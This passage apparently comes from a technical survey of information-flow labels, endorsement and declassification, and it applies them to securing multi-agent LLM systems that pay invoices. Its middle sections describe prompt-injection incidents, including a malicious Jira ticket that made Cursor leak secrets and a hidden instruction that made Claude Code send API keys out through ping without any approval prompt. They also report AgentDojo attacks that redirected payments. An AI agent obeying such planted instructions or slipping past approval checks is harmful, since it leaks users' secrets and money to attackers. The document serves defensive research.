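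The fix is to label the guess public and untrusted, so that the stored password can no longer flow into it. "Public" means the attacker can read the value, which is true of any guess the attacker typed. An attacker who can read the guess can't submit the correct password without knowing it.

The sealed-bid auction has the same flaw. Alice and Bob send bids to an auctioneer they both trust, and each bid is labeled so that it may be opened only if both of them agree. The auctioneer endorses Alice's bid, so that she can't change it, and broadcasts it still sealed. Bob then sets his bid to Alice's plus one without seeing hers. This flow is also legal, because his bid has the same secrecy label as hers. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid and opens both. If Alice bid 700 euros, Bob wins with 701.

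It is possible to modify data without being able to read it. Kanniwadi and Myers call this kind of tampering mauling and give two ordinary examples. Under some encryption schemes, a person can alter an encrypted message so that the hidden text changes in a known way. A Unix program with permission to write a file but not to read it can still add text to the end.

Cecchetti and colleagues' condition, transparent endorsement, forbids endorsing information that its provider could not have read. In the notation of the declassification rule, their typing rule is:

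```
Γ; pc ⊢ e : ℓ′    C(ℓ′) = C(ℓ)    pc ⊑ ℓ    I(ℓ′) ⊑ I(ℓ) ⊔ ∇(C(ℓ′ ⊔ pc))
---------------------------------------------------------------------------
                     Γ; pc ⊢ endorse e to ℓ : ℓ
```

C and I are the confidentiality and integrity parts of a label. The rule keeps confidentiality fixed, and the control label must be able to flow to the new label. The last condition is new and uses the symbol ∇, called the voice, which converts a confidentiality level into the matching integrity level, so public becomes untrusted and secret becomes trusted.

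With two levels, the right-hand side of the condition for a public, untrusted value is trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. The value's integrity is also untrusted, so the endorsement is allowed. For a secret, untrusted value, the right-hand side is trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted. Untrusted data may not flow to the trusted level, so the endorsement fails.

The auction needs labels that name people. Only Bob vouches for his bid, but opening it takes both Alice and Bob, so the voice of its secrecy label is their combined integrity. Bob's integrity alone is not enough, so the endorsement fails. The original labels made the bids harder to open but the auction less secure, because Alice's number could flow into Bob's bid. Giving each bidder sole control of the label on their own bid prevents that flow, and both endorsements pass.

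### Nonmalleable information flow

The secrecy rule now depends on integrity, and the integrity rule depends on secrecy. Both can be tested with four runs of a program, combining two secrets with two attacks. Eilers, Matache and Rehman (2019), in *Security-Typed Languages*, their notes on a lecture by Myers, draw the runs as a square. For the auction, the square of Bob's endorsed bids is:

| | Bob bids 701 | Bob bids Alice's bid plus one |
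|---|---|---|
| Alice bids 700 | 701 | 701 |
| Alice bids 900 | 701 | 901 |

Transparent endorsement compares the entries in each row. If two attacks have the same effect on trusted data under one secret, they must have the same effect under every other secret. Bob's two strategies agree when Alice bids 700 and differ when she bids 900, so the auction fails this condition. Robust declassification compares public outputs down the columns in the same way. The full definitions exclude uninformative cases, such as an attacker who offers a choice between two identical values.

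The conditions need one more adjustment for programs that both endorse and declassify. After the auctioneer has endorsed a bid, different bids may properly lead to different announcements, but a strict robustness test would treat this as a violation. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore apply the robustness comparison only while the attacks have had the same effect on trusted data, and the endorsement comparison only while the secrets have produced the same public data. They call the combined condition nonmalleable information flow. They proved that every program their type system accepts satisfies it, and implemented the rules in Haskell, where the compiler rejects the insecure step of the auction.

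Kanniwadi and Myers restate all of these properties more simply. For each real attacker, there must be a weaker attacker who could have produced the same results:

| Property | What the weaker attacker may do |
|---|---|
| Noninterference | neither read nor change anything |
| Robust declassification | read public data, but change nothing |
| Transparent endorsement | read nothing, and write only values it supplies itself |
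| Nonmalleable information flow | read public data, and write only values it supplies itself |

The original auction fails the last test because no bidder who has to name a number can always bid exactly one more than a rival's unseen bid. The restatement also corrects a quirk of the 2017 definition, which treats endorsement steps as visible events and so classifies an auction as insecure even if it always returns 0.

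In the invoice tree, nonmalleable information flow determines the order of the work. Cecchetti and colleagues proved that data that is both secret and untrusted must stay that way, because it isn't trusted enough to declassify and is too secret to endorse. The root's conclusion is both secret and untrusted, so the company can't combine the replies first and approve the result afterwards. It has to endorse the account number when worker A returns it, and endorse the supplier's amount before worker B compares it with the cap. The company also can't wait for B's secret verdict before deciding whether to endorse the account number, because the endorsement would then depend on a secret.

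Two-level labels make this stricter than necessary. They would also block the password change described above, since the new password is secret and untrusted. Labels that name people can record that the user who chose the password can read it, which allows the endorsement to pass. The same applies to worker B if the company treats the model as untrusted. With two levels, B's answer can never leave, but a finer label can record that the model was allowed to read the contract and the supplier was not.

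### Two estimates built from one

The auction carries over to a reasoning tree only as an analogy. Suppose the root must judge whether 48,200 euros is a fair price and requests independent estimates from two workers, D and E. D researches the market and answers 41,500. E finds D's answer in a shared notes file, adjusts it a little, and answers 41,900. The root receives two similar figures, certifies both as independent, and places much more confidence in them than one piece of research justifies.

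As in the auction, the second answer is a function of the first, and the party in charge treats it as separate. But Bob cheats to win, while E may only be saving effort. More importantly, Bob can't read Alice's bid, whereas E read D's estimate openly, so transparent endorsement would allow the root to endorse E's answer. To reproduce Bob's trick exactly, a worker would have to use a stored answer without seeing it. This is plausible because the planner in FIDES already handles variables it doesn't read.

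The repair for the auction works here too. The root can label D's estimate so that E is not allowed to read it, and release it only after E has replied. If E's answer draws on D's figure anyway, the answer inherits D's secrecy label and the endorsement fails. This prevents copying, but two workers that run on the same model can still make the same mistake without exchanging any information.

### A false answer can pass every test

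Suppose a criminal has edited the supplier's website and replaced the account number. Worker A returns the criminal's number. The number is public, and the criminal could read it. The company consults the website on every invoice, so the control label is trusted. The endorsement satisfies the typing rule of Cecchetti and colleagues, but the company pays the criminal.

This is consistent with the theorems, which limit only who can influence an endorsement and what that person could have known. Askarov and Myers's type system accepts a program that endorses an untrusted value with no test. Checked endorsement requires a test, but its typing rule would allow a condition that is always true. Even the sensible embargo check accepts a false statement when someone who asks at 13:00 claims that it is 12:30. This does no harm, because the check only has to establish that the embargo is over.

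Endorsing the customer's choice of item is similarly safe because the seller is happy with either. The account number is different because the company cares which value it gets. Myers and colleagues say that robustness was never meant to determine whether a release is secure, and the same caution applies to endorsement. *PerMIT* (2026), a system that protects an agent's long-term memory, treats a user's confirmation of an exact value as an endorsement. Under this rule, a user who confirms the criminal's account number without recognising it has still endorsed it.

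## Who may certify a worker's answer

The typing rules for endorsement restrict what may influence the decision to raise a label, but they don't settle who should make it. Security researchers have proposed several answers since the 1970s, the strictest being that nobody inside the system may make the decision.

### Levels, procedures and owners

Kenneth Biba set out the strict answer in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for a US Air Force project to build a secure general-purpose computer. Someone outside the system gives every program and file an integrity level. A program may read only files at or above its own level and modify only files at or below it. If information passes through a chain of programs, each reading one file and writing the next, its integrity level can therefore only fall or stay the same. For example, an account number from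 a supplier's website could never reach a trusted payment order.

Under a third rule, a program may call only programs at its own level or lower. MITRE treats a call that waits for a reply as two calls, one in each direction, so both programs must be at the same level. A trusted root could start an untrusted worker A, but A could not send back its answer.

Biba also described two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. This is very close to what happens to a language model's context. MITRE found this behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a program could lock itself out of files it needed to modify, and only a restart would restore its level. Under the ring policy, a program keeps its level whatever it reads, but must validate the data itself. This would make the parent the endorser.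 However, Biba expected someone to verify that the program validated the data properly, and nobody can yet do this for a language model.

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson proposed an integrity model based on commercial bookkeeping. Staff may change important records only through approved procedures, and the person who certifies a procedure may not run it. A procedure that takes in outside data must either turn it into valid data or reject it. Ivan (1991), in a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, listed this model alongside those of Biba and of Goguen and Meseguer, and found that integrity still had no accepted standard.

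For the invoice, a finance controller might certify a procedure for accepting new bank details, and a clerk would then follow it. A root model that invents its own test and applies it to worker A's answer would break this separation between certifying a procedure and carrying it out. Clark and Wilson's certifier also approves a procedure once, for every possible input. It is easier to certify a short program this way than a model that judges each case separately.

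Biba's levels need a single ranking that everyone accepts, but the company and its supplier don't have one. Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov's decentralized label model instead gives every policy an owner. The owner is a principal, meaning any person, group or program with its own security concerns. One principal acts for another if the other has delegated its authority to it. Chong and Myers, in *Decentralized Robustness*, extended the model with detailed integrity policies, which look like this:

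company ← supplier, web host

Worker A's account number could be labelled with the company's policy that only the company itself, the supplier, the web host and anyone who acts for them could have influenced it. An outside auditor who has delegated nothing to the company gives this policy no weight and has to assume that anyone could have influenced the number. The auditor therefore has no reason to trust the number more if the company endorses it.

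Chong and Myers therefore judge every downgrade from every principal's point of view. Their condition for endorsement is:

∀p, ∀q ∈ writers(p, L_from): q ∈ writers(p, L_to) or q ∉ writers(p, pc)

Here writers(p, L) is the set of principals that p believes could have influenced data with label L. L_from and L_to are the labels before and after the endorsement, and pc is the control label. If p believes that the endorsement removes q from the possible writers, p must also believe that q could not have influenced the decision to endorse. Endorsing the account number removes the supplier and the web host from the company's list of possible writers. This is acceptable if the company routinely endorses the number on every invoice, but not if it endorses the number because the website displays the words "verified account".

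Chong and Myers proved that their type system enforces robustness against every principal as a potential attacker, and built it into Jif, a version of Java with information-flow labels. The compiler doesn't need a complete list of the delegations that will exist when the program runs.

### Trusting a model with secrets but not with answers

Delegation can also be partial. *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference* (Ren, Acay and Myers, 2025) lets a principal delegate confidentiality without integrity, or the reverse. In many cryptographic protocols, for example, the parties trust each other to follow the rules but not to see each other's secrets. On a blockchain, all the information is public, but participants don't trust each other to follow the rules.

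In Ren and colleagues' framework, trusting a principal means no longer considering cases in which it is the attacker. One principal acts for another if every attacker who controls the first also controls the second. Each such delegation therefore reduces the number of attackers a program has to withstand, and they proved that adding one never makes a secure program count as insecure. A company could exploit this by declaring that its language model acts for it on integrity. No worker's answer would then be rejected because of the model's influence, even though the model would be no more reliable than before.

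A narrower delegation is more useful, where the company lets the model read the contract but does not trust its answers. Nonmalleable information flow then allows a downgrade only if everyone who could have influenced the data could also have read it. An endorser may therefore certify worker B's verdict on the price cap if the company chose the amount, but not if the supplier did, because the supplier is not allowed to read the contract.

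Ren and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls a principal's integrity also controls its confidentiality. The test relies on this assumption because, without it, an attacker who could change everything but read nothing would make almost every label fail, and no program could downgrade anything.

### Five candidates for the invoice

A worker can't usefully certify its own answer. Suppose worker A adds a note saying that it checked the account number. A has read the website, so whoever edited the page might have caused A to write the note, and the condition of Chong and Myers rules out this kind of certificate. Worker C has read only the user's figures, so if the company trusts the model, C's answer is already trusted and a certificate adds nothing. If the company doesn't trust the model, it has no more reason to trust C's certificate than C's answer.

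The parent has more information about the task, but it has to read A's answer to judge it. Reading the answer taints the parent's context, so its later decisions have an untrusted control label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes PRUDENTIA, an agent that can keep untrusted data in unread variables. Once its planner opens one without an endorsement, the context is tainted, and keeping the others closed no longer gives the agent any extra freedom to act. A parent can therefore authorise an endorsement only before it reads the answer. For example, it could decide in advance to accept whatever account number the supplier's site lists, but it couldn't read the number first and then approve it because it seems right.

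A second model could read the answer instead, which would keep the parent's context clean. But, as with FlowSeal's checker, an attacker could influence the text that the second model inspects, even if that model is very accurate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that there is no formal specification of which actions such a model would allow after which events, so nobody can prove that it will apply the intended policy. The paper also notes that attackers can develop separate attacks on a model and its guard, then combine them to get past both.

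Fixed code has the advantage that a website can't talk it into anything. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, wrote a suitable function in their LLMbda calculus. In simplified form, it is:

```
bounded_endorse(v):
    w := endorse(v)
    if w is on the approved list then return w
    else return v
```

The function endorses a copy of the value v and then tests the copy. Testing v first would mean branching on untrusted data, which would make the control label untrusted and the endorsement useless. The function returns the endorsed copy only if it is on the list. Otherwise, it returns v with its untrusted label, and the payment tool rejects it.

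If the list has n values, an attacker should be able to pass at most log₂ n bits of influence through one endorsement, although Garby and colleagues have not yet proved this bound. If the company has two accounts on file for the supplier, the website can choose between them, which gives it one bit of influence. But a new supplier has no accounts on file, so the code would need independent evidence to check the account number against.

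### Asking a person

Agent systems usually treat a person's approval as trusted, but a person who reads the supplier's page can be influenced by it just as a model can. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the "human weak link" among its security principles. It warns that users may misunderstand a permission prompt and let a malicious program through, and that administrators may set overly permissive policies.

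Another worry is confirmation fatigue, where people approve requests without thinking after seeing too many of them. The evidence on AI agents is mainly incidents. In one attack, a malicious ticket in the project-tracking system Jira caused the code editor Cursor to leak secrets from a developer's machine. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the attack worked only if the developer had turned off human approval for Jira or switched on a mode that minimises confirmation prompts. People often use that mode to let the agent work without them.

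Another attack bypassed the approval prompts. The coding agent Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it allowed the network command ping without asking. A malicious instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read API keys and send them out through the address lookup that ping performs, and even an attentive user would have seen no request to refuse.

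These incidents are a reason to ask people less often, but they don't measure how quickly attention declines as requests accumulate. A company therefore can't use them to work out how many approvals a clerk can handle in a day before the checks become worthless.

PRUDENTIA is designed to reduce approval requests through better planning. In earlier agents with information-flow control, the planner didn't have access to the security policies, so it ran into violations it could have avoided. PRUDENTIA's planner reads each tool's policy in the tool's description and tracks its own context's label, so it can predict which calls would break a policy and look for another route. It also makes a plan before deciding whether to open a variable. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, combining endorsement with this kind of planning reduces approval requests while preserving the agent's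 ability to complete tasks.

The user of PRUDENTIA can either endorse a piece of data or approve a single tool call. Suppose the assistant needs a supplier's account number for three tool calls: one to make a payment, one to add an entry to the accounts and one to change the supplier's record. All three tools require trusted input. Approving the calls separately takes three decisions. Endorsing the number takes only one, but a wrong endorsement affects all three calls. For private data, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* favors approving individual calls, because whether a release is appropriate often depends on the situation.

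### Endorsing before the data arrives

A user can also give authority in the original request. A user who writes "Pay this invoice to the account on the supplier's website" has told the assistant, before any worker opens the page, to trust the website for the account number. Garby and colleagues rely on this kind of delegation in RANDORI, an agent they wrote in the LLMbda calculus. Its planner writes a complete program for the task, including any endorsements, before the agent reads any real outside data. When the program runs, a quarantined model extracts the account number from the page, and the program endorses the number as planned.

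Plans often contain mistakes, but if the planner saw an error from a run on real data, the error message could carry untrusted text into its context and taint the next plan. RANDORI therefore tests plans on mock data first. In these tests, the payment tools do nothing and every file contains the same placeholder text. The planner then writes a final version, which runs on the real data.

The calculus gives an endorsed value the label

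pc ⊔ (requested integrity, original confidentiality)

Because this formula includes the control label pc, an endorsement has no effect when untrusted data led the program to it. Suppose an attacker plants text on the website that leads a model to generate code that endorses the criminal's account number. If the program runs this code, its control label is untrusted, so the number stays untrusted. An endorsement in the original plan still works. The authority to endorse depends on what has influenced the program by the time it reaches the endorsement, so the calculus doesn't need to identify who wrote the code.

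This protection fails if an earlier endorsement has removed the untrusted label. A plan might endorse the entire web page and then ask a model to write code based on it. The code would run with a trusted control label, and any endorsements the attacker had slipped into it would take effect. Garby and colleagues describe a stricter version of endorsement that permanently marks every endorsed value and does not allow a marked value to be endorsed again. Generated code may use only this version. It would not have blocked any plan in their banking tests, because none endorsed a value derived from an earlier endorsement. They have not yet formally defined what it guarantees.

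### Why endorsing cannot leak a secret

The label rule does not change confidentiality. If worker B's verdict is secret and untrusted, endorsing it makes it secret and trusted, and the company still can't send it to the supplier. Garby and colleagues proved that this holds for every program in the calculus, including programs that generate and run new code.

Language models give random replies, so the theorem compares probabilities. Run a program with two different secrets but the same public data, and let μ and ν be the probabilities of each public result. The probabilities may add up to less than 1 because some runs never finish. The theorem guarantees that there is a third set of probabilities ω, also adding up to at most 1, such that

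μ(r) ≤ ω(r) and ν(r) ≤ ω(r) for every public result r

Suppose the assistant always replies "received" under one price cap. It replies "received" with probability 0.9 under another, and otherwise never finishes. An ω that gives "received" probability 1 covers both, so the theorem allows this. Now suppose it always answers "yes" under one cap and always "no" under the other. Then ω would have to give both answers probability 1, for a total of 2, so the theorem rules this out.

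The difference between μ and ν is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. In the "received" example, both figures are 0.05. If every run finishes, the public results have exactly the same probabilities whatever the secret is.

All this holds regardless of what untrusted data the attacker supplies or what the program endorses. Garby and colleagues proved it in Lean, and their Lean development includes the interpreter that calls the language model.

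This theorem covers programs that change only integrity labels. The password checker of Cecchetti and colleagues, in which endorsing a secret guess helped an attacker log in, does not contradict it, because that program also declassified the result of the comparison. The theorem also gives no assurance about a company that endorses B's verdict and later releases it to the supplier, so the conditions on nonmalleable information flow are still necessary there.

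### The banking tests

Garby and colleagues tested RANDORI on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and prompt injection attacks. The banking part has 16 tasks and nine attacks on each. They ran everything three times, which gave 48 runs without attacks and 432 with attacks for each model. With two of the models, they also tested a version of the agent that could not endorse.

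| Model | Endorsement | Tasks completed without attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | yes | 36 of 48 (75.0%) | 56.1–93.9% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | yes | 36 of 48 (75.0%) | 55.0–95.0% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | no | 30 of 48 (62.5%) | 38.3–86.7% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | yes | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 42.6–86.6% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | no | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 30.9–77.5% |

The intervals with and without endorsement overlap heavily, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The benefit is probably real, though, because without endorsement the agent can't complete three of the 16 tasks, however good the model is. In these tasks, the agent must read a file and then do something that requires trusted input.

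Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5 resisted every attack in both versions. Across all three models with endorsement enabled, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. This low rate overstates what the labels achieved, because about two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool or file that the agent's plan would never use, and the planner's isolation generally defeats those without labels. In the remaining third, where the plan could have let the attack work, attacks succeeded in 2 of 423 runs. For Qwen3.7-plus, this third consists of 141 runs covering 47 combinations of task and attack. Its perfect score there has a 95% interval of 92.4–100%, with or without endorsement.

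Both failures happened with GPT-5.2 on the same task. The user asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. This is nearly the same as the invoice with an edited website. The money went to the attacker even though the user had authorised the source and the planner had written the endorsement before reading the file. Without endorsement, the agent blocks this attack but also can't pay a legitimate bill from a file. CaMeL, an earlier agent that also separates a planner from a quarantined model, failed on the same kind of payment, and its developers placed the case outside their threat model.

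When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policy checks on, it completed only 18 of 48 runs with each of GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. The comparison somewhat favors RANDORI, because its tools have looser policies. For instance, its tool for scheduling a payment requires a trusted amount but not a trusted recipient, so a criminal's account number could enter a scheduled payment without any endorsement.

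RANDORI also sets no limit on how much the planner can endorse. The user's request may justify trusting one number from the website, but the planner both interprets that request and writes the endorsement. Garby and colleagues suggest analysing plans automatically before they run. A company that did this would come closer to Clark and Wilson's separation of duty, since the planner could no longer approve its own procedure.

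## Why downgrade points were the weakest parts of classical label systems

Since the 1970s, when the US military paid for several early label systems, such systems have given some programs wide powers to relax labels. Researchers later built labels into programming languages, and web developers used a simpler version to keep hostile input away from databases and browsers. In each case, the builders could guarantee a lot about ordinary code but much less about the code that was allowed to relax labels.

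### Trusted subjects

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known military model at MITRE in the early 1970s. Its first rule bars a program from reading a file classified above its user's clearance. Its second rule, the *-property ("star property"), bars a program that is reading a secret file from writing to a less secret one. Offices that worked on paper did without the second rule because they trusted cleared staff not to copy secrets into unclassified memos. But a program might contain a Trojan horse, hidden code that does the copying while the program appears to work normally.

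The *-property also blocks harmless work. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) gives the example of a print spooler, the program that queues documents for a shared printer. If the spooler and its queued files all have the highest classification, users with lower clearances can't check on their own print jobs. Designers therefore usually give each queued file its owner's classification and run the spooler at the highest level, where it can read them all. The spooler then can't delete a file after printing it, because deleting counts as writing to a lower level. To stop used files from piling up, the designers exempt the spooler from the *-property. The spooler only needs to delete printed files, but the exemption could also let a faulty spooler copy a top-secret document into an unclassified file.

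Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, wrote such exemptions into the model for "trustworthy subjects", programs that act for a user and have been shown not to cause the kind of compromise the *-property was meant to prevent. Landwehr, who surveyed security models for the US Naval Research Laboratory in 1981, found that the model gave little guidance on which processes met this standard. Yet only trusted processes could reclassify or downgrade anything. Landwehr thought the model's main problem was that it prohibited many secure operations, so developers had to either accept severe limits on what their systems could do or rely heavily on trusted processes.

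The model's definition of security also placed no limit on relabelling. McLean (1987) illustrated this with an imaginary computer called System Z, which responds to any request by downgrading everything to the lowest level and then granting access. System Z never breaks either rule, because after the first request everything is at the lowest level. Some defenders replied that the model implicitly included a tranquility principle, which prohibits changing the classification of anything in use. McLean rejected this because one of the model's own rules for the Multics operating system violated the principle. He thought the violation was understandable, since a model that never let labels change would be too restrictive.

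### KSOS

In 1977, the Defense Department commissioned KSOS, a provably secure replacement for the UNIX operating system. Its core was a security kernel, a program that enforces the access rules on all other software. According to Ford Aerospace's *Secure Minicomputer Operating System (KSOS) Final Report* (1981), the developers used a theorem prover to show that the specification of the kernel's interface complied with a mathematical model of military security policy. For budgetary reasons, they completed only trivial demonstrations of how to prove that the code matched the specification.

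KSOS also had a large set of security-related programs outside the kernel. These handled logins, printing, backups, and changes to users' clearances and files' classifications, and many had privileges to break the kernel's rules. Ford Aerospace admitted that it achieved "little verification assurance" for this software. The developers had a security model for the kernel but none for the privileged programs, so they had no precise statement to prove about them. They made this problem worse by moving jobs such as managing directories out of the kernel to keep it small. The programs that took over these jobs were orders of magnitude larger and more complex than the same functions would have been inside the kernel.

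The integrity rules needed even more exceptions. KSOS used a version of Biba's levels to separate the software available to users, operators and administrators. Over half of the security-related software outside the kernel had high integrity, and almost all of it had to violate the integrity model to read lower-integrity data. For example, the program that checked the file system for errors had to read it. Another program, the Secure Server, ran at low integrity so that it could receive notice when low-integrity processes finished, but it also had to write to high-integrity databases.

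Ford Aerospace blamed some of this on its own labels. Biba's model has both levels and compartments for different functional areas, but KSOS used only the levels. The developers later decided that compartments could have protected objects that span several levels, such as directories. Some of the exceptions may have come from labels that were too coarse. A company that marks everything either trusted or untrusted is likely to have the same problem.

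The developers gave each program only the privileges it needed, but the program held them the whole time it ran, so someone had to verify all of the program's code. Ford Aerospace concluded that programs should instead switch privileges on just before the critical step and off afterwards. An auditor could then concentrate on a short section of code.

KSOS had one good safeguard for relabelling files. A utility opened the file so that no other program could read or change it, displayed it to the user, changed its classification and closed it. This guaranteed that the user had viewed exactly the file that was relabelled, much as Agent libOS ties an approval to the exact message. But it prevented any other trusted program from scanning the file to help the user decide. The system operator also had a file-repair tool that could change a file's security level, although only the administrator was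 supposed to do this. Anyone who audited only the official relabelling utility would have missed the repair tool.

### The ACCAT Guard

The ACCAT Guard passed messages between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one. Messages to the more classified system passed freely, but each message to the less classified one appeared on the screen of a Security Watch Officer, who decided whether to declassify it.

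The Guard's builders based it on the KSOS kernel, which allows information to flow only upward. Every downward message therefore needed a trusted process to get around the kernel's main rule, even though sending such messages was half of the Guard's job. Rushby doubted that the kernel had helped at all, and quoted Landwehr's finding that verifying the trusted processes "consumed far more resources than originally planned". Even a complete verification could only have shown that every message reached the officer and that the officer's decision took effect, not that the decision was a good one.

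Rushby criticized the whole approach. A kernel was meant to put all the security-critical code in one place, so that nobody had to examine the rest. With trusted processes, security depends on the kernel and on every exempt program, and nobody had worked out how to combine a proof about the kernel with proofs about those programs. Rushby traced the trouble to enforcing a single policy across the whole system. A printer server, for example, must put the correct classification on the header page and must not mix pages from two jobs, but the *-property covers neither requirement.

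Rushby proposed dividing a system into isolated components with a few fixed connections, and giving each critical component its own rules. His example is a device that encrypts a computer's traffic before it enters a network. The packet headers have to bypass the encryption, and the software that handles them is too large to verify, so it might send private data through the bypass too. Rushby's design puts a small program called a censor on the bypass to check that everything passing through looks like a legitimate header. The header software could still hide some data in valid-looking headers, but the censor reduces the leak to an acceptable rate. The censor is the only software in the design with a security-critical task.

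### What Jif programs had to release

The Jif language narrows the exemption from a whole program to a single statement. A declassify statement removes a principal's secrecy policy from a value, and the compiler accepts the statement only in code that has that principal's authority.

Askarov and Sabelfeld tested Jif in 2005 by writing an online poker game for players who trust neither each other nor a dealer. To their knowledge, it was the largest program anyone had written in a language with security labels. Each player secretly chooses a shuffle, and the game applies all the shuffles in turn, so no player controls the result. Cards stay encrypted until the game ends, when the players reveal their keys and shuffles so that everyone can check for cheating.

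In the two-player version, labels let only Alice read Alice's data and only Bob read Bob's. The game declassifies the data they exchange, which makes it public. An encrypted card must be declassified because its value depends on Alice's secrets, and the labels don't record that encryption has hidden them. But the compiler makes the same check whether the program releases an encrypted card or the card itself. If a programmer put the wrong variable in the declassify statement, Bob could see Alice's hand and the compiler would not report an error.

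The timing of a release also matters, because a key that is safe to publish after the game would ruin the game if published earlier. Askarov and Sabelfeld concluded that Jif, like most tools of its kind, needed richer ways to control the release of information. They also had to write helper functions to declassify large data structures. They had to supply labels by hand for the ordinary Java libraries the game used, and they warned that programmers could misuse this feature. A wrong label could relax a restriction without leaving a declassify statement for an auditor to find. Their study covered only secrecy, so it provides no evidence about endorsement.

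In *From languages to systems*, Hicks, Ahmadizadeh and McDaniel (2006) described JPmail, a secure email program written in Jif. They considered it the first real-world application in such a language, since earlier programs had been toys. Jif could achieve low-level security goals, but they needed additional tools, services and language extensions to state and enforce an email system's policies.

*Trusted Declassification* (Hicks, King and colleagues, 2006) moved some of the policy out of the code. Each principal lists the declassifiers it trusts, so a reviewer can work out which flows the policy allows without reading a particular program. In the poker game, Alice could trust only an encryption function to release her cards. The paper proves a property called noninterference modulo trusted methods, which means that secrets leak only through the listed methods. The proof does not establish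 that those methods deserve trust, so someone still has to check that the encryption function encrypts.

Later programs kept needing both kinds of exception, declassification and endorsement. Askarov and Myers reported in 2011 that both had been essential for realistic Jif applications, including games, a voting system and web applications.

### Patterns and sanitisers

The programming language Perl has a taint mode that works like a one-bit integrity label. When it is on, Perl marks data from outside the program as tainted and blocks its use in risky operations, such as running a system command. A programmer normally removes the taint by matching the data against a pattern and extracting the part that matched. Perl does not check whether the pattern is safe. A pattern that accepts only letters and digits can be a reasonable check, but `(.*)` matches any line of text and also clears the taint.

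Taint mode also doesn't record what the check was for. Suppose a program clears an account number's taint by checking that it has two letters followed by digits. The number is now safe to include in a system command, because it can't contain characters that would start a second command, but the account might still belong to a criminal.

Web applications usually rely on sanitisers, functions that remove or rewrite dangerous characters. They are meant to prevent attacks such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another user's browser. Many analysis tools once assumed that any data that had been through a sanitiser was safe. *Saner* (Balzarotti et al., 2008) tested this assumption. It first analysed how a program transformed its input, then ran the suspicious sanitising code on attack strings to see whether any survived. It found previously unknown vulnerabilities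 in real applications whose developers had sanitised the input incorrectly.

A correct sanitiser can also fail if it is used in the wrong place. *ScriptGard* (Saxena, Molnar and Livshits, 2011) found such errors in a commercial web application with over 400,000 lines of code. For example, HTML encoding protects ordinary text on a page by turning angle brackets into harmless symbols. But if the encoded text becomes the address of a link, an attacker can supply an address that begins with "javascript:" and contains no character that the encoder changes. The browser then runs the attacker's code when someone clicks the link. The paper also found values that had passed through several sanitisers in an inconsistent order, so that one could undo the protection of another.

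### What made these points weak

Almost by definition, every downgrade point suspends the rule that protects the rest of the system, so there may be nothing else to catch a mistake there. The exemptions ranged from whole programs in KSOS to single statements in Jif. Smaller exemptions are easier to check, but size can't fully explain the weakness, because a Perl programmer can remove all protection from a value with one careless pattern.

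A better-supported explanation is that developers seldom had a usable statement of what was safe to release. Ford Aerospace had no model for its privileged programs, and Bell's condition for trustworthy subjects had no clear test. The poker game is a partial exception, because cryptographers had already listed what such a game should guarantee, including that nobody learns anything about a player's hand without that player's approval. Askarov and Sabelfeld knew what they wanted but had no adequate way to express it in Jif. A written policy helps much less if the program that checks releases can't use it.

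Later researchers wrote many definitions of safe release. Sabelfeld and Sands found that the relationships between them were often unclear, and proposed some basic tests for any new definition. One is that adding a permitted release must never hide a different leak. The qualified-robustness example with the number that can never exceed 42 fails this kind of test. Researchers are still developing definitions, such as those in *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification* (Menz, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) for programs that pass functions around as values.

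It is harder to show that attackers concentrated on downgrade points. The KSOS project ended before formal security tests, the poker study was a programming exercise, and the two sanitiser studies counted flaws instead of attacks. The main reason to expect concentration is theoretical. If all code outside the downgrade points obeys the rules, as in Kanniwadi and Myers's result, an attacker gains nothing by interfering with that code. Real systems rarely meet this condition. Landwehr noted that even the final version of the Bell and LaPadula rules allowed timing channels, in which a program signals a secret by how long it takes to do something.

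The evidence that blocked work leads to more exceptions is much stronger. The print spooler, the Guard and most of the high-integrity software in KSOS needed exemptions to do their ordinary jobs. Some of the blocked operations were safe. When a kernel switches between two users' programs, it must save one program's data and load the other's. Rushby pointed out that the standard analysis of the time rejected this step because it touches both users' data, although nothing passes between them. Jif has also rejected safe code, particularly in programs that inspect security policies while running, as developers of both the email and voting systems found. An exception that silences a false alarm can look exactly like one that releases a real secret, so a reviewer who has seen many false alarms may approve the release of a secret without checking carefully.

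Reusing a check in the wrong context caused the errors in ScriptGard, but it played little part in KSOS or the poker game. This mistake is most likely where a label marks data as trusted without recording what it is trusted for. In the invoice tree, a test may show that worker A's account number is safe to store in a database without showing that it is safe to pay. If the database and payment tools both check only whether the number is labeled trusted, the payment tool will accept it on the strength of the database test.

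### The case for marked exceptions

Removing labels would not necessarily make a system safer. Ordinary UNIX had a superuser who could read any file and stop any process, and any program the superuser ran had the same power. A Trojan horse in a text editor could therefore take over the whole machine if the superuser opened a file with it. KSOS replaced the superuser with a set of special-purpose programs, each with limited privileges. Many of these programs broke the rules, but the developers knew which ones did, and the list of exceptions in KSOS is long partly because they wrote them down.

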